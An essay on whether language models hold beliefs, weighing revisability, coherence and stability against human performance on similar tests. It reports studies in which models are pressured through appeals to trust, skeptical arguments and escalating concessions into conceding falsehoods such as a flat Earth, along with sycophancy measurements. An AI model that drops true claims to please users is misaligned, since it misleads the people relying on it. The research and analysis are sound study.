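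Helton, in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that a state that can't change in response to strong counterevidence isn't a belief. It may be some other attitude, such as a supposition or a pretense. She requires only that the believer *can* revise the state with their current psychological mechanisms and skills, so it can still be a belief even if they fail to revise it when they should.

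Models in the coin study showed states of both kinds. When instructed to treat the chance of heads as exactly 55% regardless of any observations, no model revised this figure in its forecast for the next hundred tosses. That is a supposition by Helton's standard, and a sensible response to the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B's response to a figure reported by a fairly reliable source is more puzzling. It revised the figure when asked about the next toss, but not when asked about the next hundred. The model seems able to revise the figure, but the question about the next hundred tosses doesn't prompt it to do so.

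Delusions are the standard objection to Helton's condition. A man with Capgras delusion is convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, and neither photographs nor testimony will change his mind. Psychiatrists usually call this a false belief. If he is unable to give it up, Helton has to deny that he believes it. In Helton's defense, many such patients never search for the missing person or call the police, but some do act on their delusions, occasionally with violence.

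Another defense is that the man still has the ability to revise his belief but something blocks it, such as a persistent feeling that his wife is a stranger. This is plausible because some patients eventually recover. But if blocked abilities count, it is hard to show that any state fails the condition. Language models are easier to test, because an experimenter can remove a suspected block and ask again. Gemma's answer about the proteins changed from 0.643 to 0.967 when it was allowed to reason with the same evidence and weights, so it already had the ability.

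## Talking models out of the round Earth

If someone gave up every claim that a friend kept contradicting, we would start to doubt that she had believed any of them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested for this weakness using claims that models should be least likely to give up. They tried to talk two sets of eight language models out of claims such as that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4.

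### Certain beliefs and central beliefs

Sokol and colleagues credit a model with a belief if it consistently asserts a claim, gives reasons for it and draws the right conclusions from it. A core belief supports the rest of a person's view of the world, though it can be false. People usually protect such beliefs even against evidence, sometimes with bad excuses.

W. V. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. The belief that the hut is open lies near the edge, and a phone call can change it. Logic and arithmetic lie near the middle, and so much depends on them that we would revise almost any other belief first. Quine thought that even these could change in principle, but only if we revised a great many other beliefs too.

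Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some propositions, such as "I have hands", to the hinges of a door, which have to stay in place for the door to turn. On this view, checking any evidence already takes these propositions for granted, so we don't hold them because of evidence.

Both pictures are about how central a belief is, which is different from how certain it is. You may be completely certain of what you had for breakfast, but if you turned out to be wrong, hardly any of your other beliefs would change. A physicist may build her career on a theory she thinks is only 80% likely to be true. The five false claims Sokol and colleagues used all contradict beliefs that nearly everyone is certain of, but those beliefs differ greatly in how central they are.

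| False claim | What else would have to change if it were true |
|---|---|
| Barcelona is the capital of Spain | A few facts about Spain's government |
| The Apollo moon landing was fake | The history of spaceflight, and trust in its sources |
| Evolution is false | Most of biology |
| The Earth is flat | Time zones, flight routes, astronomy and gravity |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Arithmetic and everything that relies on it |

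Kim and Thorne (2024) tested centrality more directly, by checking whether models keep basic scientific knowledge when they have to give up some claim. Models tended to keep it when explaining a puzzling situation, but in other tasks they treated central and peripheral claims as equally open to revision.

### Four kinds of pressure

Each dialogue began with one of the false claims, which the models at first firmly rejected. The experimenters then tried to maneuver the model into a contradiction between the truth and something else it had conceded. They used four kinds of pressure, and adapted them to the model's replies:

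- Appeals to friendship, partnership or trust.
- Arguments that a model trained on text has no real knowledge.
- Attempts to turn small concessions into large ones.
- Criticism of the way the model was arguing.

They ran every combination of model and claim five times, in a new chat each time, and set the models' randomness to zero.

The first set was eight models released by October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them gave in, usually after three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or trust were enough to persuade each one. The models took the fewest turns to give in on the Barcelona claim and the most on arithmetic. Centrality would predict this order, so it is weak evidence that the models held some claims more firmly than others. The evidence is weak because the tactics varied between claims, and because developers may have trained the models specifically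 to resist well-known falsehoods such as the flat Earth.

In February 2026, Sokol and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight successor models and allowed up to 20 turns instead of 14. The strongest new models rejected the appeals to trust, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. Arguments about knowledge were more effective. The user argued, roughly, that the model learned everything from text it can't independently check, so it isn't entitled to be certain of anything, including the shape of the Earth. Some models accepted the general point, applied it to the claim that the Earth is round, and gave up that claim. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the newer models had become better at arguing but still did not treat any claim as more certain than the arguments against it.

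The skeptical argument is old and also applies to people, who can't prove that their senses are reliable without relying on those senses. G. E. Moore replied that he was more certain of having hands than of any premise a skeptic could offer. His reply fits the rules of probability. If some premises together imply that the Earth is not round, someone who is 99.99% sure that it is round can't consistently give those premises more than a 0.01% chance of all being true. She should conclude that at least one is false, even if she can't tell which.

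The argument about training is weaker still, because it implies at most that the model can't fully justify its confidence, not that the Earth might be flat. A model that concedes this and then puts the chance of a flat Earth at 50% has made a mistake, which is reasonable evidence that its confidence was unstable.

### One lapse in five runs

How often the models made such mistakes is harder to tell from the published results. Sokol and colleagues recorded a failure if a model gave in during at least one of the five runs. If a model gives in with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of recording a failure is

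1 − (1 − p)⁵

A model that gives in 10% of the time would have a 41% chance of failing on a given claim and a 93% chance of failing on at least one of the five. With randomness set to zero, the runs may have been similar, which would reduce this effect. Sokol and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that a user has one conversation, not an average of several. But that user doesn't get the worst of five either, so the rate at which the model gives in would be more informative.

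Suspending judgment also counted as giving in. A model that said it didn't know whether the Earth was round failed, just like one that said the Earth was flat. This makes sense if the question is whether the model kept its original commitment, but the result doesn't show that all the models came to affirm falsehoods. A model also failed if it gave in and later reversed itself. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, agreed that evolution was false, then withdrew this under further pressure and restated the scientific evidence.

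Sokol and colleagues conclude in their abstract that all current models lack a key component of human cognition, but their supplement supports a narrower conclusion. According to the main text, every model that had held out eventually gave in when the experimenters criticized its way of arguing. This is hard to reconcile with the supplement, which reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five claims, and that GPT-5.2 did not give in once in 65 turns. The supplement also mentions 19 cases in which a newer model gave in. If each case is one model with one claim, that is slightly under half of the 40 combinations.

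GPT-5.2 did give way on the moon landing after the experimenters gave it a "friendly" personality in its instructions. Sokol and colleagues infer that its usual resistance is a rhetorical tool, because people keep their core beliefs when they are in a friendlier mood. This result covers only one model and one claim, though, and GPT-5.2 never called the landing fake. It answered that it had no justified estimate, and offered 50% only to express that it was withholding judgment.

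Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that behavior alone can't show whether the newer models resisted because they had firmer beliefs or because developers had trained them to resist. The two explanations could both be true. Parents and teachers also train children to maintain that the Earth is round, and nobody concludes from this that the children don't believe it.

### Agreement with users since 2023

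Models also give up correct answers under much gentler pressure. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what a user seems to think even when it is false. Sharma and colleagues described it in detail in 2023 and traced it partly to preference tuning, because raters tend to favor answers that agree with the user.

Models can still be talked out of established facts. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a November study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, adds that all 15 models in the study gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection, but that the study doesn't give results for individual models. He ran 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only ChatGPT gave way,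 and it stopped correcting him after he claimed to be a scientist.

Models sometimes change an answer when a user questions it without giving a reason. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15–34% after false counterclaims. Models should probably change some answers when asked "Are you sure?", because the user may have noticed a problem, and rechecking a hard calculation sometimes reveals an error.

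*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) contains the most informative measurements of recent frontier models. The researchers tested two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. Each model read multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The researchers kept the claim the same and changed who made it. The models followed users somewhat more often than a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and tools far more often than users. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave a higher figure for its past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%).

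Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, each paired with a claim that supported the correct answer. These questions made up half of the new set. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources, while Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%.

Opus 5 looks much better if judged only by how rarely it gave in to users, but it also refused at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, even if every suggestion it accepted from them was correct. Even if Sonnet 5 accepted every correct suggestion from users, it must also have accepted at least 56% of the wrong ones to reach its overall acceptance rate of 78%. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. That may well be true, and the results from Shapira and colleagues do not contradict it, because they did not test the older model.

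### Matching good reasons with bad ones

A believer should change its mind in response to evidence but not mere pressure, so counting changed answers isn't enough to measure belief. Suppose half of the arguments a model is given are good, and it changes its answer after 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It then changes its answer half the time, the same score as a model that changes its answer at random half the time, regardless of the argument.

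One needs separate rates for good and bad reasons. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, subtract one from the other and call the result selectivity:

selectivity = rate of following evidence − rate of following pressure

The first model has a selectivity of 80 points and the coin-tosser has zero. Models that never change their answers and models that always do would also score zero.

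*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in four small open models. If a model first answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it first answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the correct answer. The table averages results over four question sets, and its last column applies He and colleagues' formula.

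| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after evidence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 36.6 |

The two Llama models changed their answers more readily under pressure than in response to evidence, so they did poorly on both robustness and responsiveness. All four models corrected fewer of their errors when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

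Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at learning from evidence. In one case, Llama 3.1 gave in to pressure 33 points less often after training, but it also corrected its errors 49 to 54 points less often. Training both skills together helped but did not always remove the conflict. Developers who aim only for a low rate of sycophancy may therefore produce a model that is harder to persuade even with good evidence.

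Ma et al.'s two rates come from different questions, because a model can give up a correct answer only on questions it first got right. The model was probably less sure of its wrong answers, which made them easier to change. He et al. avoid this problem by using each question in six versions. In the hardest version, a passage supports one answer, the user insists on another, and the model originally gave a third. In one comparison, an unmodified model followed the passage 44% of the time and the user 22.5%. But the passages in this version are false by design, and the scoring requires the model to follow them. A model that kept a correct answer would count as stubborn, so the benchmark partly measures how readily a model works from a given text.

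Belief-R, a benchmark that Wilie and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reasoning problems that don't depend on knowledge of the world. A model draws a conclusion from some premises, then receives another premise that may undermine it. For example, if the premises are that a hut is open whenever the warden is there and that she is there now, the model might conclude that the hut is open. If it then learns that the hut opens only when the water supply works, it should become less sure. According to Sokol and colleagues, even large models performed near chance, sometimes revising too readily and sometimes failing to revise when they should have.

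A better test would pair good and bad arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose a model has correctly answered that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and a user reports 30 summit readings above 100°C. In one version, the user took the readings in an open pot with several thermometers that agreed. In the other, the user took them in a sealed pressure cooker, where water does boil at a higher temperature. The wording, the user's confidence and the number of readings stay the same. Only the first version gives the model a reason to become less sure. The experimenter should measure how far its confidence moves, because one report should not make it abandon a well-established fact. Half of the items should concern invented facts or errors the model has made, so that it can't succeed just by defending what it learned in training.

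Sokol and colleagues' dialogues test whether a model resists pressure, but not whether it responds to good evidence. Such evidence would be easy to add in the Barcelona case, since a credible report that Spain's parliament had just moved the capital there should change the model's answer. It is hard to imagine a good argument against 2 + 2 = 4. This is the practical difference between a belief held with certainty and a central one, so a model can be right never to yield on arithmetic without being closed to evidence in general.

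### Lost belief, politeness or play

When a model says that the Earth is flat after 15 turns of pressure, it may have stopped believing that the Earth is round. It may also be saying what the user wants to hear, or treating the flat Earth as the premise of a game.

A model that agrees with a false claim only to be polite should agree less often when the user won't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and that in both cases the score depended only on accuracy. They also confirmed that the models understood the difference and could use it in another task. The user's false claim had about the same effect on the answers in both cases. This is evidence against deliberate flattery, at least on short factual questions. However, a habit of deference learned in training could persist even when the user won't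 see the answer, and the experiment did not include long emotional appeals.

Experiments that altered the weights of two small models support the view that sycophancy is partly excessive updating. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set those weights to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, and their general abilities stayed almost the same. But they also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even when those sources were right. When the researchers searched separately for the weights behind updating on reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were also in the first set. Repeating the first search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviors depend on some of the same weights but not all.

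In the long dialogues, the models look more like they are playing along. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to adopt the user's perspective on arithmetic but added that its replies would reflect it "not as claims about the world outside this conversation". Sokol and colleagues labeled this reply as giving in, although their definition excludes hypothetical scenarios. GPT-5 Mini agreed that the Earth was flat "for our purposes". GPT-5.2 drew the same distinction more carefully, offering to reason from a flat Earth as a premise but refusing to affirm it as a fact, and Sokol and colleagues counted this as resistance. When Gemini 3 Pro took back its denial of evolution, it explained that it had been trying to fit in with the user's framework. Such explanations may be inaccurate, but this one matches what the model had been asked to do.

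GPT-4o went further and described a flat world in which the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues point out that beliefs also lead to further claims in this way. The premises of a story do too, and a novelist who had agreed to write about a flat Earth would produce the same kind of detail.

The user could tell these possibilities apart by continuing the conversation. After the model gives in, the user could ask a practical question, such as what time to call a relative in Sydney from London, or how tall a lighthouse has to be for ships to see it from 30 kilometers away. A model that was only playing along or being polite should still use time zones and the curve of the Earth, while one that had changed its mind should hesitate or get the lighthouse's height wrong. The user could also say that the exercise is over, which ended most of the role-play in Smith and colleagues'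 tests, and ask about the Earth's shape again. If the model immediately says the Earth is round, without any new evidence, it probably never gave up the belief, and the dialogue mainly measured how far it would go along with the user.

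## The same standards applied to people

Sokol and colleagues ran their dialogues without human participants, so they could only assume that people would have held out longer. Most people probably would have held out longer about the shape of the Earth. But psychologists and political scientists have for decades run tests that closely resemble the six standards, and people often do badly on them. If people can believe things while failing a standard, perhaps a model that fails it can too. The strength of this argument depends on how people fail.

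### Linda the bank teller

The best-known human failure of coherence concerns an imaginary woman. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer. This breaks a rule that follows from the probability axioms:

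P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first answer must be at least as probable. Betting according to the students' probabilities would guarantee a loss, as with the hiker's bets on the hut. Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule. The table includes some of these, along with a version from a later study by their critics.

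| Question | Who answered | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate how likely each one is, from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, but "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate how likely each one is, from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |
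| How many of 200 women like this are bank tellers? How many are feminist bank tellers? | Groups of 20 and 23 students | 0% and 13% |

Expertise in the subject didn't help. When practicing physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% rated an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and that adding feminism improves the match. In interviews, most students had noticed that one group contained the other and accepted the rule in the abstract, but didn't see that it settled the question. After conceding the point, one replied, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Zheng and colleagues found something similar in models, which could cite Moore's paradox but did not use the principle behind it to work out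 what a speaker would say.

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gerd Gigerenzer argued that most of these so-called errors do not violate probability theory. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, supported this with experiments on the word "probable", which in everyday speech can also mean plausible or credible. A listener expects a speaker to say relevant things, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were only about which group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students to explain "probability" in the Linda problem to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical.

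They also asked how many of 200 women fitting a similar description were bank tellers, and the errors nearly vanished, as the last row of the table shows. To check that the wording mattered, and not just the mention of 200 women, they asked for the probability that one of the 200, picked at random, was a bank teller, and 67% broke the rule again. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (2001) points out that Tversky and Kahneman had already found far fewer errors with frequencies, so that effect was not in dispute.

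This reply explains much of the Linda result, but probably not all of the phenomenon. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of those playing for real money bet on the longer, even though the question never mentioned probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest that people may have thought they were betting on the number of each color, regardless of order, which is possible but a bit strained. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that mild incentives lowered the error rate for Linda and that letting people consult each other lowered it dramatically, especially in groups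 of three.

Human coherence therefore has no single score, since the rate of errors ran from none to nearly 90% on what is mathematically one problem. Model scores also depend heavily on the method. Qwen's probabilities conflicted much more when the experimenters read them from the first token than when the model stated them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's reply is also an example of Davidson's principle of charity, since they looked for a reading of "probable" that made the students' answers sensible. Someone testing a model should make the same effort before recording a contradiction.

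### Opinions that change between interviews

Stability is harder to score, because people may have good reasons to change their minds. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

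The changes did not look like people gradually changing their minds. If they had been, someone's answer in the third interview would have been closer to their second answer than to their first. In fact, the first answer predicted the third just as well as the second did. Converse proposed that the public consisted mostly of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that had no opinion and answered at random. If *s* is the share of people with fixed opinions, then

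share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s)/2

A result of 65% would make *s* 30%. Answers to a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power fit this picture almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion on it.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued instead that someone with a steady opinion may still answer a vague question differently each time, because neither the question nor the possible answers exactly match their view. That would also explain why the first interview predicted the third as well as the second did, since each answer would combine the same opinion with a fresh error. Achen estimated the size of these errors, applied the estimates to the earlier data, and found that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions. *Static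 Stability and Evolving Constraint* also found surprisingly stable preferences in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, using a statistical method that combines several measures of each preference.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, think both explanations are inadequate. In 53 surveys, mostly about choices between made-up candidates, they asked the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between. On average, 23% of people changed their answer. Almost none of them can have learned anything relevant in that time. People also don't seem to notice the repetition; in an earlier experiment with 9,472 people, nobody mentioned it. Clearer wording didn't reduce the changes. Asking the same leading question both times beforehand didn't reduce them either, which counts against Zaller and Feldman's (1992) theory that people answer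 based on whichever of their conflicting considerations has just come to mind.

Jenke and King conclude that human choice is partly random even when the person has a real preference. To test this, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and the country, then asked them to vote for A or B for four different offices. The best strategy is to pick A every time. Over eight experiments of this kind, about half the participants did not follow the best strategy. Many people and animals instead seem to choose each option about as often as it is likely to be right, which psychologists call probability matching. If a person gives one answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that two answers differ is

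p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.75, this is 37.5%. If everyone were equally unsteady, changes in 23% of cases would mean *p* was about 0.87.

A language model usually works this way by design, because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 87% will therefore contradict itself on about 23% of repeated pairs, like the people in Jenke and King's surveys. This is a good reason not to treat every changed answer as a sign that a model believes nothing. But the human figure concerns political choices, so it doesn't justify changing an answer about the capital of France. Random variation also differs from giving in to pressure, which pushes answers in one direction.

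### Old intuitions and corrected reports

Most adults would say that the Earth orbits the sun, but many of them thought the opposite as children, and school apparently did not erase that idea. According to Scientific American, the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel gave 150 college students 200 statements to judge as true or false. Some statements fit both science and a child's intuitions ("The moon orbits the Earth"), while others fit only one of the two ("The Earth orbits the sun"). Shtulman and Young (2024) write in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that people were slower and less accurate on the second kind, even though the matched statements were worded similarly.

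Shtulman and Young tried to remove this conflict. In one study, they gave 138 students a lesson that explained the science and refuted the common misconceptions. Afterward, the students were more accurate on statements such as "bubbles have weight", but no faster. The lesson seemed to help them choose the scientific answer without stopping the old one from interfering. Earlier studies found the same lag in science professors. They also found that people with Alzheimer's disease often returned to childhood ideas, even when they had plenty of time to answer. Shtulman reports that the intuitions persist more than four decades after people learn the science.

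Llama also retained the old law of gravity after Slocum and colleagues trained it on a cube law. But in people, the conflict between old and new answers usually shows only as a delay or a higher error rate under time pressure. An adult with a minute to think will say that the Earth orbits the sun, accept what follows from it, and give the same answer the next day. Llama switched between the two laws depending on the task, even without time pressure. One could also treat the leftover intuition as one of Stich's states below the level of belief.

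People also have trouble giving up information they recently learned. In a design that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced in 1988 and Johnson and Seifert developed in 1994, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report attributes the fire to paint and gas cylinders stored carelessly in a closet, and a later correction says the closet was empty. Participants then answer questions such as why the fire was so fierce. Many still mention the paint and gas, including some who can repeat the correction when asked. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It is much weaker if the correction also gives another cause, such as arson, probably because people otherwise have to choose between a false explanation and none.

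Participants respond to the evidence when asked directly about the closet, but they don't apply the change to questions that depend on it, which is an odd combination by the standards for models. Cohen and colleagues, and later Shi, found the same gap in edited models, which could state a new fact but not use it. A major difference is that people read the correction once, in passing, while an editing method changes the model's weights specifically to install the fact.

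Repetition can also make people more inclined to accept a claim. In *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, Mikell and Powell describe many findings that ideas seem truer to people who have encountered them before. They distinguish this from genuine belief, which also implies other beliefs and drives decisions. After reading documents labeled as false, Slocum and colleagues' models not only rated the claims as true but also used them in new tasks. People can also be insensitive to warnings that a claim is false.

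### Wrong answers for the party

A survey answer may not be sincere. American Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a president, and each side tends to err in its own party's favor. John Bullock and colleagues suspected that some of these answers expressed support for a party rather than belief. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), they offered some participants small payments for correct answers, which cut the gap between the parties by more than half. In a second experiment, they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80%.

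The second payment separates two kinds of insincerity. Some people knew the right answer but gave the partisan one anyway. Others didn't know and gave whatever answer suited their side, so their answers expressed loyalty and hardly any belief about unemployment. The payments could also have encouraged people to guess what the researchers thought was correct, which would exaggerate the effect. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) ran a similar test and found that most of the partisan gap remained.

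Shapira and colleagues' private grader was the nearest equivalent for language models to paying people for accuracy, and it barely changed how far the models followed a user's false claim. That might mean that the models' answers were more sincere than the partisans'. It might equally mean that the experimenters had no way to give a model an incentive to be accurate, whereas money works on people because we already know that they want it.

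### How much failure a believer can survive

Philosophers have responded to human inconsistency in several ways, and each has consequences for models.

Davidson held that nobody can have just one belief. To believe that a cat has run up an oak tree, you need many other beliefs about cats and trees, most of which must be true and consistent with each other, or nothing would make it a belief about a cat. He accepted that people are sometimes irrational, but thought we could recognize an error only in someone who is mostly rational. The students who misjudged Linda fit this account. They knew what a bank teller is, understood the question well enough to answer it, and gave answers that made sense as judgments of resemblance.

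Christopher Cherniak objected to theories on which a believer would draw every sound inference and remove every contradiction. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he argued that no creature of finite size could do this. Suppose someone has only 138 logically independent beliefs and wants to check them for consistency with a truth table, which has one line for each way the claims could be true or false. The table has

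2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines

A computer would need more than 20 billion years to test a person's beliefs for consistency with a truth table, even if it checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Cherniak therefore required a believer to make some of the useful inferences from its beliefs and remove some of the contradictions, but not all. Someone who lights a match to look into a gasoline tank may still believe that gasoline burns, but if he never drew any conclusion from that idea, he would show that he doesn't believe it.

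Cherniak accepted that minimal rationality has no exact boundary. It also matters which inferences a believer misses. A person can overlook a remote consequence without casting doubt on what she believes, but missing one that is obvious and useful at the time is harder to excuse. By this standard, a model that can't name the head of state of Lena Hart's new country without written reasoning has a fairly mild problem, especially if it can name them once it writes out its reasoning. Rejecting both a statement and its negation is a more serious problem.

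David Lewis explained contradictions by dividing a person's beliefs into fragments. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel, which can't all be true. According to his essay *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the first two beliefs belonged to different fragments, and the third belonged to both. Each fragment was consistent, and different fragments guided him in different situations, so he never believed the contradiction as a whole. When he finally considered these beliefs together, he decided that both the street and the railroad ran roughly northeast to southwest.

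Andy Egan added in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful. Perception gives us beliefs automatically, and some of them are false. In a mind that immediately connected every new belief with all the others, one false perception could do a lot of damage. If new beliefs stay in separate fragments for a while, the rest of the mind remains intact and can correct the mistake.

Language models look fragmented in much the same way. In Filbry and colleagues' experiment, the models' forecasts conflicted much less when all the questions were in one chat. Lewis also repaired his beliefs once he considered them all together, and his repair lasted. But a model that resolves the conflicts between its forecasts in one chat will start the next with the same weights, and presumably the same conflicts.

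Aaron Norby's *Against Fragmentation* (2014) questions whether the theory explains anything. To predict what Lewis would do, we need to know which beliefs belong together and which situations activate them. If what a person retrieves from memory changes with every small change in the task, there may be no stable fragments, and one could always invent another after the fact to explain away a contradiction. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends models by appealing to fragments, because if every rewording of a prompt has its own fragment, attributing beliefs to the model no longer predicts anything. A defender would have to specify the fragments in advance, for example one for each persona, and show that answers agree within each fragment and differ between them.

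Neil Van Leeuwen instead argues that some states that fail the standards are not ordinary beliefs. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), he describes factual beliefs as active in every practical setting, able to govern how we imagine and infer, and vulnerable to evidence. Religious credences, in his view, guide people mainly in settings such as worship, express an identity, and survive evidence that would end a factual belief. A worshipper may sincerely affirm a doctrine on Sunday and plan her week as though it had no consequences. Many religious people would dispute this description of themselves, and some stake their lives on their doctrines.

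Still, the distinction is useful, because sincerity and commitment are not enough to make something a factual belief. A model that affirms a claim only while it plays a certain character, and drops it in practical tasks, has a state that is similar only in where it operates. The analogy doesn't suggest that the model has anything like a religious person's devotion.

### The parity argument

The human results suggest an argument in defense of models:

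1. Suppose that a standard, such as coherence, is necessary for belief, so that any state that fails it is not a belief.
2. People's states often fail it.
3. Those states are still beliefs.
4. So the standard is not necessary for belief.
5. So a model's failure to meet it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

The argument is valid, and it works against a strict standard. Anyone who demands perfect obedience to the probability axioms has to conclude that hardly anybody has degrees of belief. One could accept that conclusion. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that belief belongs to a mistaken theory of the mind, which neuroscience would eventually replace. But someone who accepts the conclusion can't use the standard to contrast people with models.

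Step 3 is the weak point, because the particular state that fails the standard must itself be a belief, and showing that the person has other beliefs is not enough. Converse's respondents believed many things, but he took their random answers about housing and electric power as evidence that they had no opinion on those issues. Bullock and colleagues' second payment revealed that some partisans had no belief about the fact in question, and Van Leeuwen would reclassify some religious commitments as something other than belief. In each case, researchers concluded that people lacked a particular belief because they failed a standard. We can apply the same inference to a model without being unfair to it.

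The argument also leaves room for a less demanding standard that requires enough coherence rather than perfect coherence, and people clearly have a great deal. The hiker whose probabilities for the hut added up to 1.1 still had beliefs about it. But if her answer depended on whether the question had an even number of words, we would stop attributing any view about the hut to her. Step 4 doesn't establish how much incoherence between these extremes is compatible with belief.

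Two believers with the same number of errors can also fail in different ways. The errors about Linda are predictable: they follow resemblance, they get rarer when the question mentions frequencies, and people are embarrassed when someone points them out (most of one group of physicians seemed surprised and dismayed). We can explain these errors by attributing beliefs, since the students used what they believed about feminists and bank tellers. Some errors in models are similar, including the tendency of their probabilities to drift toward one half, which Zhu and Griffiths explained with a theory of human judgment. Others are harder to explain this way. For example, changing the format of 64 coin tosses changes their weight from 9 to 20, and no obvious belief about the coin accounts for the difference.

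Finally, we have reasons to attribute beliefs to people that do not depend on these tests. We have long watched people cross roads, keep appointments, look for lost keys and react with surprise, and attributing beliefs and desires to them predicts this behavior far better than anything else does. A bad score on the Linda problem counts for little against that evidence. With models, much of the other evidence is in dispute, because training on human text could produce many of the same signs. Agents that carry out long tasks provide more and more evidence of the right kind, but as long as the other evidence for belief is weaker for models than for people, models' errors have to count for more. The parity argument removes a bad objection to belief in models but gives no positive reason to attribute beliefs to them.

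### People and models on the same task

Researchers have to measure human performance before they can use it as a standard. Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds by an exaggerated picture of our own. He first applied it to research on animals, then extended it to machines in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021). Critics who do this point to an artificial system's embarrassing error and conclude that the system lacks some ability, without checking whether people make the same error under the same conditions. Buckner recommends giving people and the system the same task, with comparable instructions and preparation.

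In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and several models the same logic problems. Both were better at judging whether an argument was valid when its conclusion agreed with what they already took to be true. This is a failure of logic, but also a sign of integration, because background knowledge affected a task that was supposed to exclude it.

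Well-known reasoning problems are poor tests for comparing language models with people. Binz and Schulz (2023) found that GPT-3 made the same mistake as most people on the Linda problem, judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They also noted that the model's training data probably included such problems. A newer model that answers correctly may have learned the answer from its training data, so a fair test needs new characters and occupations, and human participants who haven't studied the problem.

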